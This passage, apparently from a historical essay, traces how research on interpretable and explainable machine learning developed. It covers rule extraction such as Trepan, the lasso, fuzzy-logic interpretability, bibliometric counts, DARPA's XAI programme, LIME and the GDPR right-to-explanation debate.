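- if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false.

The network outputs yes for 8 of the 32 possible inputs. The rules cover exactly those 8, so their fidelity is 1. Shortening any rule would make it wrong for some input.

This quickly becomes impractical. A rule can require a feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so $n$ yes-or-no features allow $3^n$ possible rules. Five features allow 243 rules, while 23 features, as in the credit data from FICO, would allow about 94 billion even if every feature were yes-or-no. Some researchers limited the length of the rules or considered only combinations that appeared in the training data. Others extracted rules for one unit at a time. In a single unit, each input pushes the total in only one direction, so the search never has to consider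 both the true and the false version of a feature. This reduces the number of possible rules to $2^n$, which is still over 8 million for 23 features.

Craven and Shavlik's own method, Trepan, avoids the search by treating the network as a teacher. It works in these steps:

1. Trepan replaces the known outcomes of the training cases with the network's answers.
2. It invents further cases that resemble the real ones, and has the network answer those too.
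3. It looks for a question that separates the yes cases from the no cases well, and splits the cases into branches by their answers. The question may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. It chooses the branch where more detail would help most, invents more cases for it if there are too few, and splits it in the same way.
5. It stops when the tree reaches a size the user has set, or when the remaining branches are almost certainly all yes or all no.

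To choose a branch $N$ in step 4, Trepan calculates

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of all cases that end up in the branch, and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. A branch with 30% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.03. A branch with 5% of the cases and a fidelity of only 0.5 scores 0.025, so Trepan works on the larger branch first, although the tree does much worse on the smaller one. And because Trepan uses only the network's answers, it works on any other kind of black box as well.

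Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on five problems where networks were more accurate than ordinary decision trees. In diagnosing heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases, Trepan's tree in 83.2%, and a tree that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data in 74.6%. The accuracy of Trepan's tree, as distinct from its fidelity, also fell between the other two on the remaining four problems.

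The trees were not always easy to read, either. Craven and Shavlik describe Trepan's and C4.5's trees as roughly comparable in size, but for recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), Trepan's trees contained 105.5 references to features on average, and C4.5's contained 7. They took the number of references as a good indicator of comprehensibility and didn't ask anyone to read the trees.

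Researchers would later call this post-hoc explanation. Craven and Shavlik's keywords include "rule extraction" and "comprehensible models", but neither "interpretable" nor "explainable".

### Simple, comprehensible and intelligible models

Data-mining researchers, who look for useful patterns in large databases, had a practical reason to want readable results, because a database's owner has little use for a pattern nobody can read. Robert Holte's much-cited 1993 paper in *Machine Learning* tested rules that use only one feature. On most of sixteen commonly used datasets, the best of these rules was nearly as accurate as far more elaborate methods. Holte called the rules "simple", and the paper's title begins "Very Simple Classification Rules".

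For a long time, "comprehensible" also meant little more than "small" in practice. Researchers counted the rules in a list or the nodes in a tree, and some borrowed a limit of seven items from a 1956 psychology paper on short-term memory. Michael Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Bibal and Frénay found a similar complaint in papers from 2006 and 2011.

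By then a few researchers had begun to test how well people understood models. In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues gave users decision tables, decision trees and written rules, and measured how accurately, quickly and confidently they answered questions about them. The same year Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed people pairs of models and asked which was more "understandable". Alex Freitas brought the arguments together in a 2014 position paper, "Comprehensible Classification Models". He also argued that a model can be too simple. A doctor may reject a tree with three nodes, however easy it is to read, because it can't capture the complexity of the patient's condition.

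"Intelligible" came into use with a 2012 paper on additive models by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke. They used "intelligible" in the title, but wrote in the abstract that complex models are no longer "interpretable" by users. They don't seem to have distinguished between the two words, and a search of abstracts for "interpretable" would have found the paper.

Researchers in human-computer interaction also used the word "intelligibility". In 2001, Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards applied it to "context-aware" systems, such as a device that changes its behaviour when it infers from its sensors that the user is in a meeting. They wanted such systems to show users what they had inferred, how they had inferred it, and what they were doing about it. That kind of explanation is closer to MYCIN's answers to WHY than to a curve in an additive model.

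### Fields that already used "interpretable"

Statisticians had always interpreted their models, in the sense of working out what the numbers meant. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) gives them much of the credit for decision trees and additive models, two families of models from the 1980s that people can read. In the 1984 book that popularized decision trees, Leo Breiman and others promised "insight and understanding".

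By 1996 "interpretable" was a selling point. Robert Tibshirani's paper on the lasso, now one of the standard methods in statistics, says in its abstract that the method gives interpretable models. The lasso predicts an outcome $y$ by multiplying each feature $x_j$ by a coefficient $\beta_j$ and adding up the results. It chooses the coefficients to minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

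"Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso" describes a method that minimizes a formula's errors on past cases while keeping the total size of its coefficients within a limit $t$. When $t$ is small, the best fit usually sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a lender with 23 facts about each applicant might get a formula that uses six. A title search for "interpretability" would miss this paper.

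It would also miss Breiman's 2001 paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", which gives models letter grades for interpretability. Hansen and Rieger quote his line "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". Breiman gave an F to random forests, his own invention, which combine the votes of many trees and predict much better. He concluded that accuracy and interpretability conflict. Hansen and Rieger object that a tree becomes hard to read once it is deep or uses many features, and that even simple linear models can be misleading. Lipton makes the same objection to long lists of rules.

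Stefan Rüping used the word "interpretable" in the title of his 2006 doctoral thesis at the University of Dortmund, "Learning Interpretable Models". Bibal and Frénay summarize its three-part definition of interpretability. People must be able to understand the model, and to do so in the time they have, since with unlimited time a person could arguably understand anything. The model must also be accurate, because otherwise a lending policy of approving everyone would be the most interpretable one.

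Language researchers used "interpretability" in another sense. Programs often represent a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) retells an example that Brian Murphy and colleagues published in 2012. They found the position in the list where "pear" had its highest number. The words that scored highest at that position were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", so nobody could say what the number stood for. Murphy's group developed lists in which each position had a recognizable theme. To test them, they showed people five high-scoring words and an intruder, such as "quickly" among "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet". A position is interpretable if people can pick out the intruder. Alona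 Fyshe's ACL paper, one of the eight early papers in Nauta and colleagues' count, extends Murphy's method with recordings of brain activity.

The largest group may have been in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. An applicant whose debts equal 60% of a year's income might count as having "high" debts to a degree of 0.7 and "medium" debts to a degree of 0.3. A rule such as "if debts are high and time in the job is short, refuse" applies more or less strongly depending on these degrees. Such rules are easy to understand when a person has written them. But a learning algorithm can improve its accuracy by shifting the boundaries until "high" begins at 20% or means nearly the same as "medium". The rule's wording stays the same, but "high" no longer means what a reader would expect. Fuzzy-logic researchers called this problem interpretability and were publishing on it by 1999.

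In *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, José Alonso, Ciro Castiello and Corrado Mencar (2018) tried to measure this group's share. In October 2017 they searched Scopus for documents with "interpretab", "comprehensib", "understandab", "explainab" or "self-explanat" in the title or keywords. They found 5,735 documents, the earliest from 1960, and their chart shows the yearly number growing significantly from 2000. Limiting the results to computer science, mathematics and engineering from 2000 on left 3,737 documents, or about 210 a year. Of these, 1,054 (28%) also matched "fuzz", which they round up to "about one third".

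The 210 papers a year can't be compared directly with Nauta and colleagues' 5 for 2014, because Scopus covers far more than twelve conferences and nobody checked these results by hand for relevance to AI. The second most cited paper in the collection is about students who learn better by explaining their own steps to themselves. The keywords include a scale for rating the quality of aerial images and a branch of mathematical logic, and "understandability" appears mostly alongside software engineering. The search also left out "explanation", "intelligible" and "rule extraction". The 28% is therefore hard to interpret. It is the fuzzy-logic share of papers that use certain words, and since researchers in fuzzy logic favoured "interpretability", the search was more likely to find their work than work like Craven and Shavlik's.

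The count shows that "interpretability" was in regular use long before 2014, in a literature that most machine-learning researchers didn't read. When Alonso and colleagues mapped which authors were cited together, the fuzzy-logic authors formed two tight clusters, clearly separate from the other authors.

### One problem or several?

Some of these words would match Nauta and colleagues' title search and some would not.

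| Group | Usual word | Early text | What they built | Main period | Does the word match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Explanation | Scott and colleagues, 1977 | Answers to WHY and HOW | 1970s to early 1990s | Yes |
| Symbolic learning | Comprehensibility | Michalski, 1983 | Programs that learn readable rules | 1980s and 1990s | No |
| Neural networks | Rule extraction | Andrews and colleagues, 1995 | Rules and trees that imitate a network | Late 1980s and 1990s | No |
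| Data mining | Comprehensible, intelligible | Holte, 1993 | One-feature rules, additive models | 1993 to 2014 | No |
| Statistics | Interpretability | Tibshirani, 1996 | Formulas with few features | From the 1990s | Yes, but seldom in titles |
| Fuzzy logic | Interpretability | Work from 1999 | Fuzzy rules that keep their meaning | From 1999 | Yes, but mostly published elsewhere |

Papers that use different words from the table can be counted together only if those words mean the same thing. Bibal and Frénay reviewed the literature and concluded that many authors use "understandability" and "comprehensibility" as strict synonyms of "interpretability", while other words used alongside it refer to different problems. A model is *justifiable* if it agrees with what experts already know, and *acceptable* if they are willing to use it. Their two-page summary, *Introduction to Interpretability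 in Machine Learning* (2016), adds *usability*, with Freitas's rejected tree as the example. People have to understand a model before they can judge any of these qualities, but they can understand it and still reject it. For example, the pneumonia model gave asthmatic patients a low risk. That pattern was clear to anyone who read the model, but no doctor would have accepted it as a guide to treatment.

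These words are only loose synonyms. Rüping's "interpretability" includes accuracy, which "comprehensibility" normally does not. Murphy used "interpretability" to discuss what a single number stands for, and fuzzy-logic researchers used it to discuss whether "high" still means high. The expert-system builders had a different problem, since they already had readable rules but lacked the reasons behind them. All these groups wanted a person to be able to follow a program. A broad history can include all of them, but a history of methods for explaining learned models should leave out MYCIN and probably most work on word lists.

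The groups also reinvented each other's ideas. In 1993, Swartout and Moore listed what a good explanation needs, including fidelity to the program, understandability and enough detail to justify the decision. Hansen and Rieger find most of Lipton's 2016 requirements in that list, and note that Lipton didn't know of the list.

Bibal and Frénay looked for work on the problem under any name, and their 27 references, all from 2014 or earlier, give a rough idea of how titles changed. Only one of the 16 published before 2010, Rüping's thesis, has a word beginning with "interpret" in its title, compared with five of the 11 from 2011 to 2014. Seven of the 27 titles have "comprehensible" or "comprehensibility", and none has a form of "explain". The sample is tiny, and Bibal and Frénay chose it for a paper about terminology, so they may have deliberately looked for variety. A few of the older references,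 such as the psychology paper on memory, aren't about learned models. But the difference is large, and it suggests that "interpretable" was already becoming more common in titles a few years before Nauta and colleagues' count begins.

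## Did interest in understandable models fall before 2015?

Several surveys report that researchers lost interest in explanation for some years before the recent boom. If so, the low counts for 2014 and 2015 could mark the end of a temporary decline. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (*Machine Learning Interpretability*, 2019) describe "sporadic interest" since the 1970s, first in explaining expert systems, then neural networks about a decade later, and recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) in the 2000s. They write that progress slowed about ten years before their article, so around 2009, because AI researchers turned to predictive power and explanation took "a back seat". Complex models such as deep neural networks later renewed interest.

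Carvalho and colleagues cite references for the early work and the new wave, but give no data or reference for the slowdown. Adadi and Berrada's survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), also treats the subject as new. It calls the research "young" and the debate about it "new", but neither word implies that interest had fallen.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* goes further and describes an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, with little new research. Its chart of publications per year covers only the papers found for its own review, so a period with few papers could mean that few existed or that the reviewers missed them. Hansen and Rieger believe the opposite, that the focus on interpretability has "only increased" since the early days of intelligent systems. They give no publication counts and cite a 2018 tutorial on deep neural networks.

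### Numbers, shares and prominence

These authors may disagree partly because "interest" can mean the number of papers on a topic, their share of all machine-learning papers, or their presence at the leading conferences. Suppose researchers published 2,000 machine-learning papers in 1995, 60 of them about understandable models, and 10,000 in 2010, 100 of them on that topic. The number rose by two thirds, but the share fell from 3% to 1%. Suppose also that six of the 1995 papers on understandable models appeared at leading conferences, but only three of the 2010 papers did. Someone who followed only those conferences would think interest was falling, even though the total number of papers on the topic had grown.

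A topic's share of papers can fall even when interest in it does not. Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, analyzed 168,757 papers from 25 journals and conferences. They used a program that groups words that occur together into topics and estimates how much of each abstract belongs to each topic. Computer vision fell from between a quarter and a third of all publications in the 1990s to about 10% in recent years, though researchers had hardly lost interest in it. The total number of papers had grown exponentially, and much of the work on images had moved to deep learning, which Borges and Cajueiro treat as a separate group of topics.

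### The end of the expert-systems boom

By the same method, the share of publications on expert systems fell from a peak of 17.42% in the 1990s to about 1.53%. The number of these papers fell only if the total number of publications grew less than about elevenfold. The choice of sources probably also raised the early share, because the collection includes the journals *Knowledge-Based Systems* from 1991 and *Expert Systems with Applications* from 1992, but papers from the AAAI conference only from 2008.

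The commercial collapse of expert systems is easier to establish. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in them at around $1 billion in 1985. Users then found that the programs were unreliable on cases at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. Companies and governments cut funding.

Research on explanation declined along with expert systems, in which, as Clancey (2019) recalls, explanation had been an obvious requirement. Researchers built fewer expert systems, and therefore fewer that could explain themselves. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives this as the main reason for the "winter" in explanation research. This is strong evidence that one kind of explanation research declined, but weak evidence about interest in understanding models learned from data, because the decline could have happened without anyone caring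 less about explanation.

Title counts again exaggerate the change. Senator found eight papers with "expert" in the title at AAAI in 1980, and says that expert systems disappeared from AAAI titles after 1989. But IAAI, a separate conference for applications, began in 1989, and 21 of its 73 papers from 1989 to 1991 had "expert" in the title, as did 16 of the 86 from 1992 to 1996. Even at the height of the boom, most relevant titles lacked the word. In 1983, only 6 of the 19 papers in AAAI's expert systems category had "expert" in the title. Senator adds that when AI is out of favour, researchers avoid the term in funding proposals and write "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Some researchers who seem to have left the field may therefore have continued their work under another name.

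### Explanations for users, decade by decade

The best figures come from *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020). In August 2016, Nunes and Jannach searched four publishers' databases for papers that mentioned explanation, justification or argumentation together with expert systems, decision support, recommenders or similar programs. They found 1,209 papers and kept 217, of which 190 either proposed a new technique for producing explanations or described a tool that gave them. They see a plateau in the 1990s, stagnation in the 2000s and a considerable increase after that. The totals in the first three rows below follow from percentages they report.

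| Papers | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 to August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New techniques | 15 | 23 | 22 | 41 |
| Tools | 17 | 39 | 18 | 15 |
| Techniques and tools together | 32 | 62 | 40 | 56 |
| Explaining rule-based systems | 28 | 33 | 11 | 7 |
| Explaining machine learning | 2 | 13 | 12 | 24 |

The combined number of papers fell by about a third between the 1990s and the 2000s, and their share of computer science papers must have fallen further, since the field was growing. Almost all of the drop was in papers describing tools. Nunes and Jannach suggest that researchers used to be more willing to accept a description of a working tool as a research contribution. If so, the drop partly reflects a change in what journals and conferences would publish.

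The number of new techniques and the number of papers about explaining machine learning barely changed, but the number of papers about rule-based systems fell by two thirds. The review is therefore evidence of a decline in the 2000s, but mainly in explanations for hand-written rules. Researchers also evaluated their explanations more often, in 12 of the 40 papers from the 2000s compared with 8 of the 62 from the 1990s.

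Carvalho and colleagues place the slowdown around 2009, but in these figures the number of new techniques rose from 2.2 a year in the 2000s to more than 6 a year after 2010. Some of the increase may have come in 2015 and 2016. But if the old rate had continued until the end of 2014, about 11 new techniques would have appeared by then, and the other 30 would have had to appear in the last twenty months. The rise probably began earlier.

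The review covers only explanations of particular decisions for the people who use a system. It leaves out pictures that help data scientists understand their own models, and methods that extract rules from a network without showing how to present them to users.

### Rule extraction and its revival

In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks. The first method appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. The work then declined, and they suggest this may be because researchers had become less interested in neural networks. It has picked up again in recent years.

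El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched for "rule extraction", "neural networks" and common variations, using the same terms for all years. The recovery in their count therefore can't have come from the growing popularity of the word "interpretability". If anything, they would have missed recent papers that no longer used the term "rule extraction".

The decline is less certain. El Mekkaoui and colleagues added papers listed in seven earlier surveys, three of them from the 1990s, which made papers from that decade more likely to be included. They also left out fuzzy rules and rules extracted from models other than neural networks. In 2008 David Martens and others published an overview of rule extraction from support vector machines, which were then a popular alternative to neural networks and also hard to understand. Some researchers were evidently still working on the same problem with a different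 kind of model. So although the review is fairly good evidence that papers about neural networks declined, it is poor evidence that interest in extracting rules did.

### Judging models by accuracy

Carvalho and colleagues blame the slowdown on the pursuit of predictive power. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) supports this, pointing out that definitions of machine learning after Donald Michie's kept accuracy but neglected comprehensibility, which is harder to measure. This favoured statistical methods over programs that learned readable rules. Researchers can show that a model with 84% accuracy on a test beats one with 82%, but they have no agreed score for how easy a model is to read.

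People complained about the neglect of understandable models well before 2009. Hansen and Rieger quote a 1998 paper, "Interpretable Boosted Naïve Bayes Classification", which says that methods that combine the votes of many models had "marginalized the importance of comprehensibility". Bau also dates the change to the late 1990s. Researchers had much more data by then, and readable models did not handle it as well as some opaque ones. In language modelling, for example, supporters of decision trees reported that the trees did worse than n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it.

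This testimony suggests that understandable models were losing prominence, and probably their share of papers, from the late 1990s. It doesn't show that the number of papers fell, because people who complain that a topic is neglected are often still working on it, and the 1998 paper is an example. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to earlier slumps in machine-learning research. If so, the demand for explanations had been strong enough to hold back a whole family of models.

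There is little direct evidence about the leading conferences. AAAI had workshops on explanation in 1990 and on "explanation-aware computing" in 2007, and NIPS had one on rule extraction in 1996. Carvalho and colleagues omit all three from their list of 14 events or series of events on interpretability, of which the earliest began in 2014, two more in 2016, four in 2017 and five in 2018. The list is therefore good evidence that organizers became more interested after 2014, but not of how interested they were before.

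### Work that continued through the 2000s

The bibliography of *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* is itself evidence against a long lull in research on explanation. Its lists of work on explaining classifiers and neural networks include at least eleven papers from 1995 to 2011. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published "Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances" in 2008, and David Baehrens and colleagues published "How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" in 2010. Both appeared in journals, which the search by Nauta and colleagues did not cover. Other researchers wrote about explanation in tutoring programs and in programs that reason with probabilities or from past cases.

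Some of the most careful work was in brain imaging. Scientists trained neural networks to recognize mental activity from brain scans, then made maps showing how important each small region of the brain was to the prediction. According to Hansen and Rieger, one group compared nine ways of interpreting such data in 1999, and in 2001 Hansen and others showed how to put maps from different methods on a common scale and average them.

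They also checked whether the maps were stable, for example by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and comparing the two maps. A region that looks important in only one map may do so by chance. Repeating the comparison with different splits shows how much each region's score varies, and dividing each score by its variation makes unreliable regions less prominent. Researchers who make similar maps for deep networks face the same problem, and Hansen and Rieger want them to use this method.

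Statisticians were also finding ways to examine accurate but unreadable models. Leo Breiman introduced a way to measure how important each feature was to the predictions of his random forests, which Molnar and colleagues call a milestone. To measure the importance of income in a lending model, an analyst shuffles the incomes so that each applicant gets somebody else's, then runs the model again. If its accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, the model was relying heavily on income. If the accuracy stays at 80%, income hardly mattered or another feature carried the same information.

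These examples show that research on understandable models never came close to stopping, and they fit Rudin's impression of a large literature spread over many fields. Interest may still have declined somewhat, since a few good papers can appear in any decade. Molnar and colleagues themselves describe interpretability in machine learning as "underexplored" during these years. Together with Nunes and Jannach's steady figures for machine learning, the examples suggest that the topic's share of the field probably shrank because the rest of the field grew.

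### The effect of deep learning

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its first five guesses included the correct name for about 85% of the pictures, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. Bau calls this win an "earthquake" for interpretable machine learning, because it showed that researchers could get much more accuracy by accepting models with many layers that nobody had designed to be readable. People who wanted both that accuracy and an understanding of the model now had to study it after training.

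*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* identifies two groups who needed explanations of AI systems. Users and other outsiders could not tell how the systems reached their decisions, so they might be unable to defend using them. Developers often did not understand their own systems. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* dates the revival of interest to 2016 and gives the developers' need as its first reason. It also mentions that companies building safety-critical products may have to explain how a system works before they can get it certified and sell it.

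If this account is right, much of the later growth was real. A change of vocabulary can make existing work easier to find, but papers about what AlexNet's layers respond to could not have been written before AlexNet existed. Such work followed quickly, including "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" in 2013. Rule extraction also revived under its old name, which suggests real growth, though it is a much smaller line of work. Neither example shows how much of the total increase came from new demand.

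Deep learning can't be the only cause, however. In the last column of Nunes and Jannach's table, 13 of the 24 machine-learning papers explain recommender systems that draw at least partly on other users' preferences. Online shops had their own reasons to want explanations, such as persuading customers to buy and making them more satisfied with the service. Some of this research would probably have happened without AlexNet.

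The success of neural networks may at first have reduced the share of papers about understanding models. Researchers could start training larger networks immediately, but the need to explain them grew as the networks spread to more uses. Molnar and colleagues say interpretability took off around 2015, a few years after AlexNet. If papers about accuracy multiplied first, the topic's share was unusually low in 2014 and 2015, and those years are a poor guide to earlier decades.

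## How did "explainable AI" become the common name?

The name "explainable AI" first appeared in a computer game. It caught on more than a decade later, after the US defence research agency DARPA had used it for a large programme. Deep learning may explain why more people wanted to understand their models after 2012, but not why so many of them chose this name. Statisticians and fuzzy-logic researchers already used "interpretable", and "explainable" had faded along with expert systems.

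### A feature in an army training game

The University of Southern California and a commercial games company built the game, Full Spectrum Command, to train US Army captains. As Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, the player commands about 120 soldiers in a battle in a town. The player starts by giving each platoon a task, such as clearing a building. The game's AI then breaks each task into smaller ones, down to where each soldier should go. For example, one squad secures the perimeter while the others assault the building floor by floor and room by room.

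Players might not see how their orders had led to the soldiers' actions, because there were so many steps in between. Van Lent and colleagues worried that some players would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for their own failures.

The game gave its explanations after the battle. During play, it logged every shot, new unit and change of task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. The player could then replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. The questions covered the platoon's mission, its progress, how it was divided into squads, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The game looked up the platoon's state at that moment and filled in a ready-made sentence, such as "2nd platoon's mission is clear building", followed by the steps of the mission.

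None of the five questions was a "why" question. The game had no record of why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because its programmers had written down the order of the steps without the reasons. Swartout had found the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor twenty years earlier, and van Lent and colleagues suggested much the same remedy, a program that works out its tactics from basic principles and can retrace how it did so. They had also removed questions about squads and smaller teams, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers said it had high training value, but the results didn't cover the explanations.

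Carvalho and colleagues credit van Lent's group with coining "XAI". The word "explainable" was already in use, and van Lent and colleagues named the Explainable Expert System among their inspirations. They applied the word to AI in general and abbreviated "explainable AI" to "XAI".

The name didn't spread at once, perhaps because it belonged to one feature of one product, and the paper appeared among the emerging applications at a conference on applied AI, where people who trained neural networks had little reason to look. People had also written the soldiers' tactics by hand, so the game had no learned black box to explain. The group kept the name, however. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues, including van Lent, used it for a tool that let characters in a tactical simulation answer questions, and they planned to add an automated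 tutor.

### DARPA's programme

On 10 August 2016, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* invited researchers to propose new machine-learning methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its examples included an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for investigation, and an operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) added that the user would be an expert in the task but not in machine learning.

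The announcement suggested three strategies:

- "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learn features people can recognize, or training a second network to put explanations into words.
- "Interpretable models" meant using other kinds of model with a readable structure. One example was a method for learning short lists of rules that Rudin had helped to develop.
- "Model induction" meant treating any model as a black box and working out a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs.

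"Explainable AI" therefore covered both of the bank's options in the loan example, and "interpretable" named one branch of it. DARPA also assumed that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, and drew a graph of this trade-off that Rudin later attacked.

David Gunning, the programme's manager, later gave a reason for the name in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). They write that DARPA called it "explainable" rather than "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to help people through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explanation. They don't say where the phrase came from. The 2016 announcement cites both van Lent's paper and the earlier DARPA work on Explainable Expert Systems, so the agency could have taken the adjective from either.

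DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. XAITK, the website of a toolkit connected with the programme, dates the planning to 2015 and the research to 2017–2021. For the first eighteen months the teams chose their own test problems. They compared people who saw full explanations with people who saw partial explanations, people who saw none, and people who used an ordinary system that couldn't produce explanations.

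The agency's own account of the results is modest. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of working through one could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. The slides don't give the size of any of these effects, and people can like an explanation without understanding the system any better.

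One technique from the programme also made models more accurate. It checked whether a network was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as it had in training, and corrected some of the network's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% for recognizing types of bird, and from 87.5% to 88.9% for types of aircraft.

### Did the programme spread the name?

The timing fits. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) reports a Scopus search for English-language journal articles published from 2015 to 2025 with "explainable AI", "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" in the title. The search returned 3,629 articles, none from before 2017. It left out conference papers, so the name may have appeared in titles a little earlier, but it reached journal titles only after DARPA's announcement.

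The research itself was growing before DARPA could have had much effect on it. The count by Nauta and colleagues rises from 2016, and researchers must have submitted nearly all of that year's conference papers before the announcement in August. The teams didn't start until May 2017. The timing of the 2018 jump fits the programme better, but it also fits the spread of deep learning and new European rules on data.

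The funded teams can't have produced most of the literature, either. If each of the twelve had published 25 papers by the end of 2022, they would have produced 300, less than 6% of the 5,199 papers that Jacovi collected. So if the programme made the name common, it did so mostly because people outside it adopted the name.

There is some direct evidence that DARPA influenced how others wrote about the field. Eight days after DARPA's announcement, McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016) presented XAI as something DARPA wanted to fund. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who worked in Spain and France, began with Gunning's definition of XAI before proposing their own. Carvalho and colleagues, in Portugal, wrote that the field's main goal was "to create a suite of interpretable models and methods", closely matching DARPA's wording. Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than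 timing, because it shows that authors had read DARPA's text or something based on it.

The programme also had close links to the first workshops that used the name. David Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, and Trevor Darrell, who led the team at Berkeley, helped to organize the second XAI workshop at IJCAI, in 2018, and had edited the papers from the first. By May 2017 the first workshop's website had a list of related work, so the organizers had in effect given newcomers both a name and a reading list. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper submitted to that workshop, used the list as a sample of the field.

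Press coverage is harder to judge. Gunning (2017), a progress report on the programme, includes a slide of 14 headlines from that year. Seven contain a form of "explain" and none contains a form of "interpret", but Gunning presumably chose stories that suited the programme.

On this evidence, DARPA probably did a lot to spread the name "explainable AI" but much less to expand the research. No one can say how common the name would have become without the programme. Someone could get closer to an answer by counting how many of the first few hundred papers with "XAI" in the title cite DARPA or repeat its definition, excluding papers by the teams it funded.

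### LIME and the habit of explaining predictions

Six months before DARPA's announcement, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released the paper "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier". A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". DARPA gave their method, LIME, as its example of model induction, so LIME can't have been a product of the programme.

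LIME explains one decision at a time. Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant $x$. LIME creates many altered versions of the applicant, with different debts, incomes and so on, and runs them through the network. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the network's outputs, counting the versions most like the real applicant more heavily. Formally, it looks for the formula $g$ that minimizes $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures how much $g$ differs from the network $f$, $\pi_x$ sets how much each version counts, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. If high debts have the largest weight towards refusal, the bank can give them as the main reason. The formula describes the network only near this applicant, so another applicant may get a different one.

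Trepan had used a network's answers in a similar way in the 1990s, but to build one decision tree for the whole network. LIME was much easier to apply to a single loan or photograph. Jacovi found that explainable-AI papers in computer science cite LIME more than any other computer science paper, with 1.4% of the citations.

LIME's effect on the vocabulary is less clear. The letters stand for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", so the name contains both words. In the same year, the same three researchers also presented "Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" at a workshop. The second paper on Jacovi's list is about a related method, SHAP, and has "interpreting" in its title. LIME made it common to explain individual predictions, but someone who used it could describe the work with either word.

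### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. In the summer of 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contains no such right. It mentions a right to an explanation of a decision already reached, but only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create duties by itself. Article 22, which is binding, lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but it doesn't mention explanations. The European Parliament had wanted to put explanations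 into the binding text, but the final version left them out.

Other articles require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that a person who doesn't know the basis for a refusal can hardly contest it. They thought it reasonable to call this a right to explanation, whatever the recital's status.

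In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles in the case of the Austrian phone customer. The dispute had years to influence how researchers wrote before that ruling. The GDPR doesn't use the words "explainable" or "interpretable", but the argument about it put "explanation" into the titles of widely read papers. Some researchers treated the question as settled. Clinciu and Hastie wrote in 2019 that XAI "is mandated by regulation, such as the GDPR". Believing that gives people a reason to work on explainable AI, and to call it that, even if lawyers still disagree.

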